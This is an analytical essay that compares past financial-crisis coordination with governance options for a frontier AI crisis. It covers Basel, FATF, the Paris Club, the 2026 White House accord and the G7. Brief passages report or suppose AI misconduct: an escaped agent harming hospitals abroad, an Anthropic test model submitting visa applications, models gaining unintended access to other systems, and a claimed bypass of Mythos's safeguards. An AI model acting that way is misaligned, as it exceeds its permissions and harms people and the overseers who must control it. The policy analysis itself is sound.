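In 2023, the Swiss government used emergency law to suspend the right of UBS and Credit Suisse shareholders to vote on the merger. It could do this because both banks were Swiss. In 2008, a shareholder vote had stood in the way of Barclays buying Lehman, and no single government was both able and willing to remove it.

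Swiss officials feared that a bail-in would unsettle markets just after several American banks had failed, and thought that a merger would give customers certainty by Monday morning. The merger calmed the markets. Credit Suisse repaid the state-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August without using it. The Financial Stability Board concluded that the bail-in procedure was sound because it had given the Swiss a workable alternative to the merger they preferred. It recommended better arrangements for emergency lending, more preparation for different kinds of rescue, and contact with more foreign authorities.

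Arturo Bris, a finance professor, said the rules had proved "totally useless" because they ignored how fast a banking crisis moves (Jones 2023, *Global watchdog reveals tensions at heart of Credit Suisse debacle*, Reuters). Arthur Wilmarth, an American banking lawyer, asked how anyone could rely on a procedure that the regulators in charge didn't believe they could use under stress. Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England had complained that the Swiss departed from the "playbook" and made it unclear whether large banks would face a bail-in. The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, replied that winding up such a bank was legally possible but would do considerable economic damage.

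Bris's point about speed looks weak because the plan was ready on the day. Wilmarth has a better case. The FSB was also judging its own rules, in a review it prepared with the authorities involved and its members approved. Even by the FSB's account, there were unsolved problems. SEC staff thought a bail-in would face legal challenges under American securities law, and Jones reports that US authorities had warned against a bail-in.

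The foreign regulators knew about the merger option, but the Swiss alone decided to use it. The other governments lost little from that choice because the bank's foreign businesses stayed open. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what they would have done if Switzerland had saved the Swiss bank and let the American or British parts fail. Some bondholders abroad did lose money, and regulators in Britain, Hong Kong and the EU had to reassure investors in similar bonds. In October 2025 a Swiss court found that FINMA had no legal basis for wiping out those bonds, and FINMA appealed. As with Icesave, the legal dispute over who should have paid continued for years after the emergency.

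### What made the difference

| Case | Public money | Who had to agree | Would they all have lost if talks failed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM | None | 14 firms and the fund's partners | Yes, by similar amounts | Rescue |
| Lehman | Refused in public, possible in private | 12 banks, Barclays and two governments | Yes, but unequally | Bankruptcy |
| Fortis | Each state's own | Three governments | Less so once each could save its own part | Break-up |
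| Landsbanki | Too little in Iceland | Three governments | No, because a loss for one was a gain for another | Asset freeze and lawsuit |
| Vienna Initiative | Yes, mostly from treaty bodies | Dozens of banks and public bodies | Yes | Steadier lending |
| Credit Suisse | Yes, Swiss | One government and two banks | Yes | Takeover outside the joint plan |

Six cases can't prove much, but some patterns are fairly clear. A backstop, or public money available if private money runs short, helped in Vienna and Zurich. LTCM didn't need one because its losses were small enough for its creditors to absorb. Fortis had plenty of public money and still broke up, so a backstop does not hold a group together when each government spends only on its own part.

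Having few parties also helped, but the distribution of losses mattered more. The Vienna talks involved far more parties than the disputes over Fortis and Landsbanki, which involved three governments each. The talks succeeded because every party expected to be worse off if the others left, and because the international organisations had something to offer each of them. The convener's credibility also depended on what it had done before. In 1998 the banks had seen no recent bailout that might give them hope of public money, but in 2008 they had watched the Fed pay for Bear Stearns six months earlier.

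The group of companies in a frontier AI crisis would be small, because only a handful can train the most capable models. A meeting of the American ones would be smaller than the final talks over LTCM, and the US government could probably convene it within a day. But nobody has the standing to summon an American and a Chinese company to the same meeting, and the Lehman weekend suggests that a convener's influence falls sharply at the border, even between close allies.

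Whether losses must be shared depends on the crisis. Suppose that several companies find that their next models can break into most of the world's software. Each would rather hold its model back if the others do, but none wants to be the only one losing customers. The banks in eastern Europe were in a similar position, and non-binding promises could work here. Central banks could see from regular reports whether each parent bank had kept its money in the country, but governments would be able to see only whether a company had released a model to the public, not whether it was using the model internally.

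The theft of a model's weights is much worse in this respect, because the thief gains by making everyone else worse off. An escaped AI agent that damaged hospitals abroad would resemble Icesave, because one country's company would have caused the harm, another country's citizens would suffer it, and the home government could reduce its own bill by delaying. If a single company had to switch off its model for everyone's safety, its rivals would gain its customers, so they would have less reason to share the cost than LTCM's creditors did.

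There is largely no financial backstop for an AI crisis. Governments could pay hospitals for the cost of working without a model, or compensate a company for turning it off, but no international body has money set aside for this, as the IMF did for the financial crisis in 2009. The cost would also be hard to estimate. LTCM's rescuers knew that they were putting in $3.6 billion, and UBS knew that the Swiss state would cover losses after the first 5 billion francs. Officials dealing with an AI model that had spread through thirty countries might, like Darling, be asked to accept a liability that nobody could estimate.

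Governments could still compensate victims before agreeing on who should bear the loss. Britain paid the Icesave savers within weeks, while it was still arguing with Iceland about who owed the money, and recovered it over the next seven years. An informal meeting is much more likely to agree on who will pay victims initially than on who will ultimately bear the loss.

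## Whether non-binding commitments are kept

After an informal meeting reaches an agreement, its members have to carry it out at home, often months later and against opposition from people who weren't at the meeting. Financial regulators have decades of experience with this problem. The Financial Stability Board's charter (2012) "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations," and the *Charter* of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) states that the Committee's decisions "do not have legal force."

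Both bodies decide by consensus, so a member can block a standard it opposes. In return for a seat, members promise to implement the agreed standards at home and to let other members examine how they did it. Basel members also promise to meet a deadline the Committee sets.

### How bodies without legal force get compliance

Basel standards become binding on banks through national rules, so compliance depends mostly on domestic law. The weak point is that each government decides whether to write those rules and how strict to make them.

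Other members can influence that decision in several ways. The mildest is peer review, in which officials from other countries study a member's rules and publish what they find. FSB reviews end in recommendations, while the Basel Committee also publishes a grade, which newspapers and investors can use more easily. Banks and investors can add pressure by avoiding a country with a bad report.

Exclusion is the harshest form of pressure behind non-binding commitments. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint standard for bank capital, which other countries' banks might have to meet to do business in New York and London. Japan had resisted a common standard, but it soon joined the talks, and by December the whole Basel Committee had published a draft. The 1988 agreement, now called Basel I, was legally voluntary, but the threat of exclusion from the two most important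 financial centres did much to bring it about.

### The Basel record

Basel I set a standard for banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. The Basel Committee wrote it for the international banks of about a dozen rich countries, but more than 100 countries eventually said they had adopted it. Daniel Ho's *Compliance and International Soft Law* (2002) examines why countries adopted it when nothing obliged them to. Governments can announce adoption fairly easily, and a count of adopters doesn't show how much capital their banks held, although the spread of Basel I is often cited as the great success of soft law.

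The Basel Committee began grading its members' rules in 2012. Assessors from other countries compare the national rules with the Basel text, estimate how much each difference lowers banks' capital requirements, and award one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. China and Switzerland both amended their rules during their assessments and then received the top grade. This is good evidence that grades matter, because the two governments gave up deviations they could have kept.

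In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" overall, the lowest mark any member has received for its capital rules. Eight of the 14 parts were compliant and four were largely compliant. The worst part was the rules on derivatives, which let banks ignore one kind of risk when they traded with industrial companies, pension funds and governments. The EU also cut the capital banks needed for loans to small businesses by about 24 per cent.

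Both exceptions had strong supporters in Europe, and the EU kept both. It extended the small-business discount to larger loans in 2019 and left the derivatives exemption in place when it revised the rules in 2024. The grade was public and embarrassing, but European banks could go on borrowing and trading abroad as before.

The last part of the Basel III reforms, agreed by the Committee in December 2017, has been the hardest test so far. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and a lower estimate lets them hold less capital. The 2017 package limits this reduction by setting a floor for a bank's risk-weighted assets at 72.5 per cent of the standard method's figure. Suppose the standard method gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own model gives €55 billion. At 8 per cent, the bank would need €4.4 billion of capital under its own model,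 and the floor raises this to €5.8 billion. Banks that gain the most from their models therefore have a large incentive to oppose the rule.

Members were to apply the package from 1 January 2022. The Committee moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic, and all three jurisdictions below missed the new date.

| Jurisdiction | Start of the 2017 package | Exceptions and delays |
|---|---|---|
| EU | January 2025 | Postponed the part on trading losses twice, to January 2027 |
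| United Kingdom | January 2027 | Gives banks that use their own models for trading losses until 2028 |
| United States | No final rule by the start of 2026 | Abandoned a 2023 proposal that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent |

American banks campaigned against the 2023 proposal, and regulators promised to soften it, then started again. Britain's regulator cited uncertainty about American plans as a reason for its latest postponement, and the European Commission wanted to protect European banks from a competitive disadvantage. Reciprocity was now weakening the agreement, because each government had less reason to impose the cost on its own banks while the United States, the largest financial market, had not done so.

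### Rules on paper and rules under strain

A country can copy a standard faithfully into its law and still relax it when it becomes hard to meet. In early 1998, when falling share prices were reducing Japanese banks' capital, the Japanese government let banks value the shares they held at the purchase price instead of the lower market price. This raised the banks' reported capital without adding any money. Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan reported capital above the 8 per cent minimum that March, and the government nationalised it in October.

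Banks can also follow a rule in a way that defeats its purpose. Lehman Brothers reported a core capital ratio of about 11 per cent days before it went bankrupt, well above the minimum. Valukas, the bankruptcy examiner, found that it had moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet shortly before publishing its accounts for the second quarter of 2008, which made it look less indebted than it was. Even honest banks can assess the same risks very differently. The Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical borrowers and published the results in 2013. For some banks, the differences could move a reported capital ratio of 10 per cent up or down by as much as two percentage points.

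Relaxing a rule in a crisis is sometimes sensible, and governments sometimes restore the rule afterwards. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve let large banks leave US government bonds and their deposits at the Fed out of one capital measure, so that they could keep lending and trading during the pandemic. Banks lobbied to keep the exemption, but the Fed ended it on schedule a year later.

Switzerland likewise set aside the joint plan for Credit Suisse only when the emergency came. An AI company might for three years run every safety test it promised, then skip one the week a rival launches a better model.

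### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has no treaty either, but its penalties are stronger than the Basel Committee's. Assessors check a country's laws against 40 recommendations and judge whether the laws work. A country with serious weaknesses that agrees to fix them goes on a public "grey list". One that doesn't cooperate can go on a "blacklist", and the FATF asks other countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures to blacklisted countries.

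The grey list works without forbidding any transaction, because banks elsewhere treat customers in a listed country as riskier and either check them more closely, which is expensive, or drop them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), tries to measure the damage using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 42 of which had been on the list.

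A country may lose foreign money in the quarter it is listed for other reasons, such as a recession or a rise in American interest rates. A researcher can control for these, but there are dozens of candidates, and the result may depend on which ones the researcher picks. Kida and Paetzold used a technique called lasso, which shrinks the weight of variables that add little and drops many of them altogether, so the choice of controls depends largely on the data. They estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. In separate estimates, direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 per cent.

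For a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion, this would mean losing about $1.9 billion in a quarter. That is a very large effect for a list with no legal force, and there are reasons to doubt its size:

- The FATF lists countries because their financial systems have weaknesses, and those weaknesses may drive investors away on their own. Lasso can only control for what the researchers measured.
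- Money began leaving some countries a few quarters before the announcement, so it is hard to separate the effect of the list from the effect of what investors already knew.
- Listings are rare, and the dates of their effects are uncertain. For seven listed countries, Kida and Paetzold also had to work with estimates of quarterly GDP.
- Several earlier studies found little or no effect, although one, using payment messages between banks, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments.

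Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper of the Inter-American Development Bank, estimated a much smaller effect, a fall in inflows of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They used related methods to choose the controls, and also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published each decision. This comparison showed a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which is easier to attribute to the announcement because little else should change on that date. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss came back after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

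For the same imaginary country, the lower estimates come to between $325 million and $650 million a quarter. A finance minister would still work hard to avoid that. So being on the list does seem to punish countries, but mostly emerging economies and those most open to foreign trade and capital.

Lagarda and Verastegui note that their results concern financial flows, not crime, so the results don't show whether listing reduces money laundering. They also cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. A government under pressure can pass a law in a few months, but training investigators and convicting people takes years and is harder for an outside assessor to see.

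The United States was not grey-listed in 2016, when the FATF gave it a failing grade for not knowing who really owned American companies. This wasn't clearly special treatment, because one failing grade isn't enough to put a country on the grey list. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the grade in 2024. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement.

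### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company the White House now lists as SpaceX, among the signatories.

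The accord asks for four layers of control at each company. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that the controls work, an external auditor should check them independently, and a committee of independent board members should oversee the other three layers. Banks and listed companies have organised their risk controls in much the same way for years.

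*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that the original text had no penalties and no timeline. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force.

| Deadline | Promise | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must finish |
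| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | How long the timeline may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | What the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether it must take place |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs' promises to hire auditors remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, even if it didn't receive its first report until 2028.

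The company hires the auditor, and AI auditors don't yet have an equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors apply. Even with such rules, the arrangement can fail. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before it collapsed in 2001. Congress then set up a separate regulator to inspect auditors. AI has no such regulator, and the companies themselves are to meet regularly to agree on standards.

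The government's role is to monitor companies and warn them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and, with the national cyber director, runs its working group on the accord (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In October, when the task force took up the case of an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, its leaders announced that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. But no new laws or rules were discussed at the first official meeting that week. The task force has 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI, ending around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline in the accord. A company that misses the January deadlines would therefore do so just as officials are deciding whether voluntary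 promises are enough, which may be the best reason to expect companies to meet the deadlines.

Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no procedure for dealing with a company that breaks it. Existing law might apply indirectly. A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor could face a case for deceiving the public or its investors, but one that admitted missing the deadline probably would not. The government is also a large customer and could take its business elsewhere, though it has not promised to do so. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the accord was agreed but did not sign it, and there is no penalty for staying out.

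Outsiders also have to be able to see whether commitments are kept. In August 2026 the same industry agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models, and the administration doesn't plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders can't know which models it covers or at what thresholds, so they can't tell when a company ignores it. The Basel Committee publishes its standards and its compliance grades, but the EU still kept its exceptions.

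### What happened to earlier promises

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced safety commitments from seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Apple joined a year later, bringing the number of signatories to 16. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time of the announcement that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord addresses only the first of these gaps, since each company will have a named auditor.

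In 2025, researchers scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on their promise to protect model weights. A low score doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because it may prefer not to describe its defences, but it does mean that outsiders couldn't confirm the company had kept its promise.

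The Seoul commitments were more specific. At a summit in South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including Zhipu from China, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define in its framework the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep risk below that level. Four more companies joined later.

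By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework of some kind, according to METR, a research group that tests AI models. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the eight that had not. xAI published a draft on the day the summit opened and promised a final version within three months, but did not produce it until August. A 60 per cent success rate isn't bad when there is no penalty for missing the date. But several of the 12, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had already published a framework before they signed.

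AI companies have found it harder to follow their safety frameworks than to publish them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google described the initial release as experimental, but a group of British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that would let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to halt training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

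These changes are defensible, since a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival and make nobody safer. European governments make the same argument about Basel III and American banks. But a promise that lapses when a competitor ignores it offers little protection in a race, when other governments would most want to rely on it.

Part of the Seoul promise has since become law, which is also how the Basel standards gained their force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Signatories to the EU's code of practice make a similar commitment. The California fine is tiny for companies of this size, but following the framework is now a legal duty, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to object before it skips a step.

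### Two readings of the record

On a hopeful reading, countries keep non-binding commitments when someone punishes those who break them. Japan accepted Basel I when its banks risked losing access to New York and London, and countries on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list change their laws to get off it because foreign banks avoid them. Without punishment, as when the Basel Committee graded the EU materially non-compliant in 2014, governments comply only until compliance becomes expensive.

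George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance often shows only that an agreement required little. On this sceptical view, governments sign what they already meant to do, so they comply without changing their behaviour. The companies that had safety frameworks before Seoul fit this description. The White House accord, which Zuckerberg reportedly drafted, also fits it to some degree. Its clause about models that gain unintended access to other systems came after three signatories had disclosed such incidents, and they had good reasons of their own to prevent more.

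Evidence from finance partly supports both the view that non-binding commitments change behaviour and the sceptics' view that they only record existing plans. Members did change their rules when reviewed, but the changes that lasted mostly required little of them or were backed by a market penalty. The sceptics are probably right about most of what AI companies have promised so far.

Market pressure on AI companies would also be weaker than pressure from the grey list. Foreign banks avoid listed countries largely because their own regulators fine them for handling criminal money, so that penalty also depends on domestic law. No law penalises a hospital for buying a model from a company that failed its safety audit. Customers might still leave after a serious failure, especially if insurers refused to cover them, but a company is unlikely to lose sales for missing a deadline for a board meeting.

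This makes the December deadline a weak test of whether a company is serious about the accord. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of the companies are serious and half are complying only for show. If 95 per cent of the serious ones hire an auditor on time and 90 per cent of the others do too, then hiring one raises the chance that a company is serious from 50 to only about 51 per cent. Publishing an audit that found a major failing would be stronger evidence. If 70 per cent of the serious companies would do that and only 20 per cent of the others, a company that did so would have about a 78 per cent chance of being serious. The accord doesn't require any company to publish its auditor's findings.

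## Who takes part and who is left out

More than 100 countries adopted Basel I, but only about a dozen had a say in writing it. A frontier AI crisis could produce the same imbalance overnight. A few governments could agree that a company must switch off a model that hospitals and banks in a hundred other countries use, and those countries' governments might learn of the decision only when the model stopped working.

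Small groups are faster largely because fewer members can hold up a decision, at least in bodies that work by consensus, such as the Basel Committee and the FSB. If each member had a 95 per cent chance of being ready to agree within a few hours, independently of the others, a group of seven would have about a 70 per cent chance of agreeing in time, a group of 20 about 36 per cent, and the 193 members of the United Nations about one in 20,000. The real odds for a large group are better than that, because governments follow one another's lead and a large group can also vote. But many governments would refuse to join a body that could bind them by vote to something they opposed.

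### Why outsiders accept a decision

A government that had no part in a decision may still treat it as legitimate. It may have consented earlier, for example by ratifying a treaty that lets an organisation decide. It may judge mainly by results and accept a decision that worked. Or it may judge the procedure by whether the group that decided warned those affected, listened to them and applied the same rule to its own members.

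Informal bodies depend mostly on results for their legitimacy. Few governments questioned the right of six central banks to cut interest rates together in October 2008, because cheaper credit suited most economies. But nobody knows the results of a decision when it is made, so an official asked to shut down a data centre would have to judge the request by the group's record or its procedure. A new AI body would have no record, so its procedure would matter a great deal.

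Consent can also be weaker than it looks. A state that ratifies a treaty agrees to general rules, perhaps years before a crisis that none of the negotiators foresaw. It may also sign because the consequences of staying out are too severe.

### How the financial bodies widened

A currency crisis began in Thailand in July 1997 and spread to Indonesia and South Korea. The G7 asked Hans Tietmeyer, the head of Germany's central bank, how governments could spot such trouble earlier, and on his advice it set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea did not get seats. The Forum started with the G7 countries, soon added Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore, and admitted Switzerland in 2007.

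The next financial crisis began in the rich countries' own banks, and over a few months in 2009 both main financial bodies roughly doubled their membership.

| Body | Members at the start of 2009 | Members at the end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Forum, then the FSB | 12 economies | 24 economies and the EU |
| Basel Committee | 13 economies | 27 economies |

China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Korea were among the countries that joined both bodies. The rich countries now needed them. At the London summit that created the FSB, G20 leaders also promised to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion, and China later agreed to buy up to $50 billion of the IMF's notes. Thailand, which had little to offer, still has no seat on either.

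Adding members did not obviously slow the Basel Committee. With 13 members, it took five years to get from its first proposal for Basel II, in 1999, to the final text. With 27 members, it published the main text of Basel III one year after the first proposal. The comparison favors the larger group, which was working under the pressure of a crisis, but it suggests that pressure can matter more than the number of members. It is also not clear that the newcomers followed the rules less faithfully, since China's capital rules received a better grade than those of the EU, which includes several founding members.

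In 2011 the FSB added six regional groups, covering the Americas, Asia, the former Soviet states, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. The groups bring in about 70 more jurisdictions, and a member and a non-member co-chair each one. Non-members can comment on drafts and describe how a rule would affect them, but they have no seat in the plenary, which makes the decisions. Roughly half of the world's states belong to neither the FSB nor a regional group.

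Chatham House concludes that countries shut out of the negotiations after 2008 had governance "imposed on them", and that this helped entrench inequities that persist today. Trade finance is a small example. Importers in poor countries often need a bank's letter of credit, a promise to pay the seller that usually lasts a few months. Basel rules could make a bank hold capital against the letter as if it lasted at least a year, which made it more expensive. The Basel Committee waived the one-year minimum in October 2011, but only after the rule was in place and the World Bank and the World Trade Organization had pressed these countries' case in talks.

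### The Paris Club

The Paris Club is probably the clearest example of a body that meets when needed. It began in 1956, when Argentina could not repay several governments and they met with it together in Paris. The group has since reached more than 470 agreements with about 100 debtor countries. It has 22 permanent members, most of them rich, and no founding treaty or legal status. The French Treasury provides the chairman and a small secretariat.

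Before negotiating with the Paris Club, a debtor agrees an economic programme with the IMF. Its officials then travel to Paris, where the chairman carries offers between them and the creditors. The talks often finish within a day or two. They produce non-binding minutes, which each creditor turns into a binding contract with the debtor, much as central banks put their swap lines into contracts. The debtor also promises to seek terms at least as good from lenders outside the club.

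That promise matters because no lender wants to forgive a debt so that the debtor can pay somebody else. If a country owes 100 and can repay 60, equal cuts let each creditor recover 60 per cent. If an outsider owed 10 insists on full payment, the club recovers 50 of the 90 it is owed, or 56 per cent, which members can probably tolerate. If the outsider is owed 40, the club recovers only 20 of 60, or 33 per cent, and each member has good reason to stop forgiving debt.

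China became a major lender outside the Paris Club. Between 2006 and 2020 the Club's share of the foreign debt of 73 poorer countries fell from 28 to 11 per cent, while China's rose from 2 to 18 per cent. China attended some meetings as a guest but did not join. Anna Gelpern and her co-authors studied 100 Chinese loan contracts in 2021 and found that nearly three-quarters committed the borrower to keep the debt out of the Paris Club.

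On 13 November 2020 the G20 and the Paris Club adopted a Common Framework, under which China and other newer lenders would negotiate in the same committee as the older ones. Zambia defaulted on its bonds the same day.

| Date | Event | Months since default |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Zambia defaults | 0 |
| February 2021 | Zambia asks for help under the framework | 3 |
| December 2021 | IMF staff and Zambia agree on a programme | 13 |
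| June 2022 | The creditor committee first meets, with China and France in the chair | 19 |
| August 2022 | The IMF approves a $1.3 billion loan | 21 |
| June 2023 | Governments agree in principle on $6.3 billion of debt | 31 |
| November 2023 | Governments reject Zambia's separate deal with bondholders as too generous to them | 36 |
| June 2024 | Zambia completes a revised deal with bondholders | 43 |

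China caused only part of the delay. Zambia changed government in August 2021 and had no IMF programme for its creditors to work from until late that year. But the Paris Club also waits for the IMF, and after the IMF's approval Zambia's official creditors still took ten months to do what the club often did in days. They disagreed about which Chinese lenders counted as official, and China wanted the World Bank to take losses too. Ghana applied in January 2023 and had an agreement in principle a year later, so the larger group seems to have become faster with practice.

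How much China's absence would matter in an AI crisis depends on what the group wants to do. If governments are sharing a warning or repairing software, a group without China still protects its members. Holding back dangerous models achieves little if an outsider releases an equivalent. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to a UN scientific panel summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A US-led group would therefore have most of this computing power, but a single strong model from outside the group could defeat an agreement to hold models back.

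### The order of 12 June

The US acted alone in the fastest government action on a frontier model in 2026. On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic placing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls that covered every location abroad and every foreign person inside the United States. An official explained to Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release.

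According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. It said that officials had described only one narrow technique, which found a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the order, as Anthropic describes it, made no exception for allied governments.

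The administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A few government-approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the danger justified the order, because the two accounts of the flaw conflict. The procedure is easier to assess. Foreign users had no warning and no chance to object. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. If the flaw had been as serious as officials feared, consulting allies for a week would have been dangerous, but calling them the same evening would have added little risk.

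### The lunch at Évian

The G7 leaders met at Évian in France three days later. On the last day, 17 June, they had lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The leaders of India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt were also there. Bitter (2026) notes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that France invited a leading AI company from every G7 country and one from India. He reads this as a sign that the other countries did not want to depend on the United States.

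Hassabis proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that an unnamed source told CNBC Amodei wanted cooperation on access to frontier models and on chip trade, with China excluded. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead on standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch produced nothing binding.

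Emmanuel Macron, the French president and summit host, said it was a "good thing" that Washington saw the danger in such models but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday. Macron (2026), *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, describes the plan that came out of the summit as a platform for democracies to set common standards and share what they learn about security risks. China was not part of it. But on 11 June France had held a video call between the G7, its partner countries and China on trade and economic imbalances. Macron called it the first of its kind in over 20 years. The G7 could hold a similar call for an AI incident.

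Lutnick offered the allies a scheme under which "trusted partners" would get the latest American models. iTnews also reported talks on the scheme in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The Washington think tank CEPA warns that access could become a privilege, and notes that China had reportedly got into Mythos despite the restrictions. The threat of losing access would give a US-led group a serious penalty, like the threat of exclusion behind Basel I, which most informal bodies lack. But only the United States could use this penalty, so it would not hold the United States to the group's rules. The scheme might also push allies to build their own models. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the June order has already damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

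Fewer countries took part when ministers turned to emergencies. The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss the security of frontier models and the protection of children. The same five partner countries joined only for the item on children, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. On security, the ministers considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work when something serious and fast-moving happens, and left it as an option. The G7 already has four channels that touch on the subject, for digital policy, cyber security, finance and foreign affairs, but nobody connects them.

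Canada wants a larger body. Its AI minister raised the idea of a "technology stability board" with G7 and G20 counterparts in September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), and Prime Minister Mark Carney has said it could resemble the Financial Stability Board.

### The UN Global Dialogue

On 6 and 7 July the United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, after six months of consultation that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. Participation in earlier AI agreements was much narrower. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that about a hundred states had joined none.

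The Dialogue would make a poor crisis forum, though. The United States sent a White House adviser, not a minister. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not authorised any after that. Governments were the only group in the consultation to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computers and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking is sensible for a state with few computers and no frontier companies, but it means emergencies are not the main focus of the broadest forum.

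Its weakness in binding companies comes from the agreement behind it. Chesterman points out that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed to bring their own laws into line with human rights but only "called on" technology companies to respect them. He is more hopeful about gradual effects, since human rights law also began with promises that many states made but that required little of them.

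China has started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July. People at a Brookings discussion that month noted that no Western states and few African ones had signed, and called it more for show than a source of clear commitments. Pax Silica, an American initiative on chips and supply chains, had 24 signatories by then, many of which wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

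### What each forum lacks

| Forum | United States | China | AI companies | Small states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 and invited partners | Yes | No | At the Évian lunch | Only through the EU |
| G20 | Yes, as host in 2026 | Yes | Through a separate business summit | Only through the EU and the African Union |
| UN Global Dialogue | At working level | Yes | Alongside governments | All |

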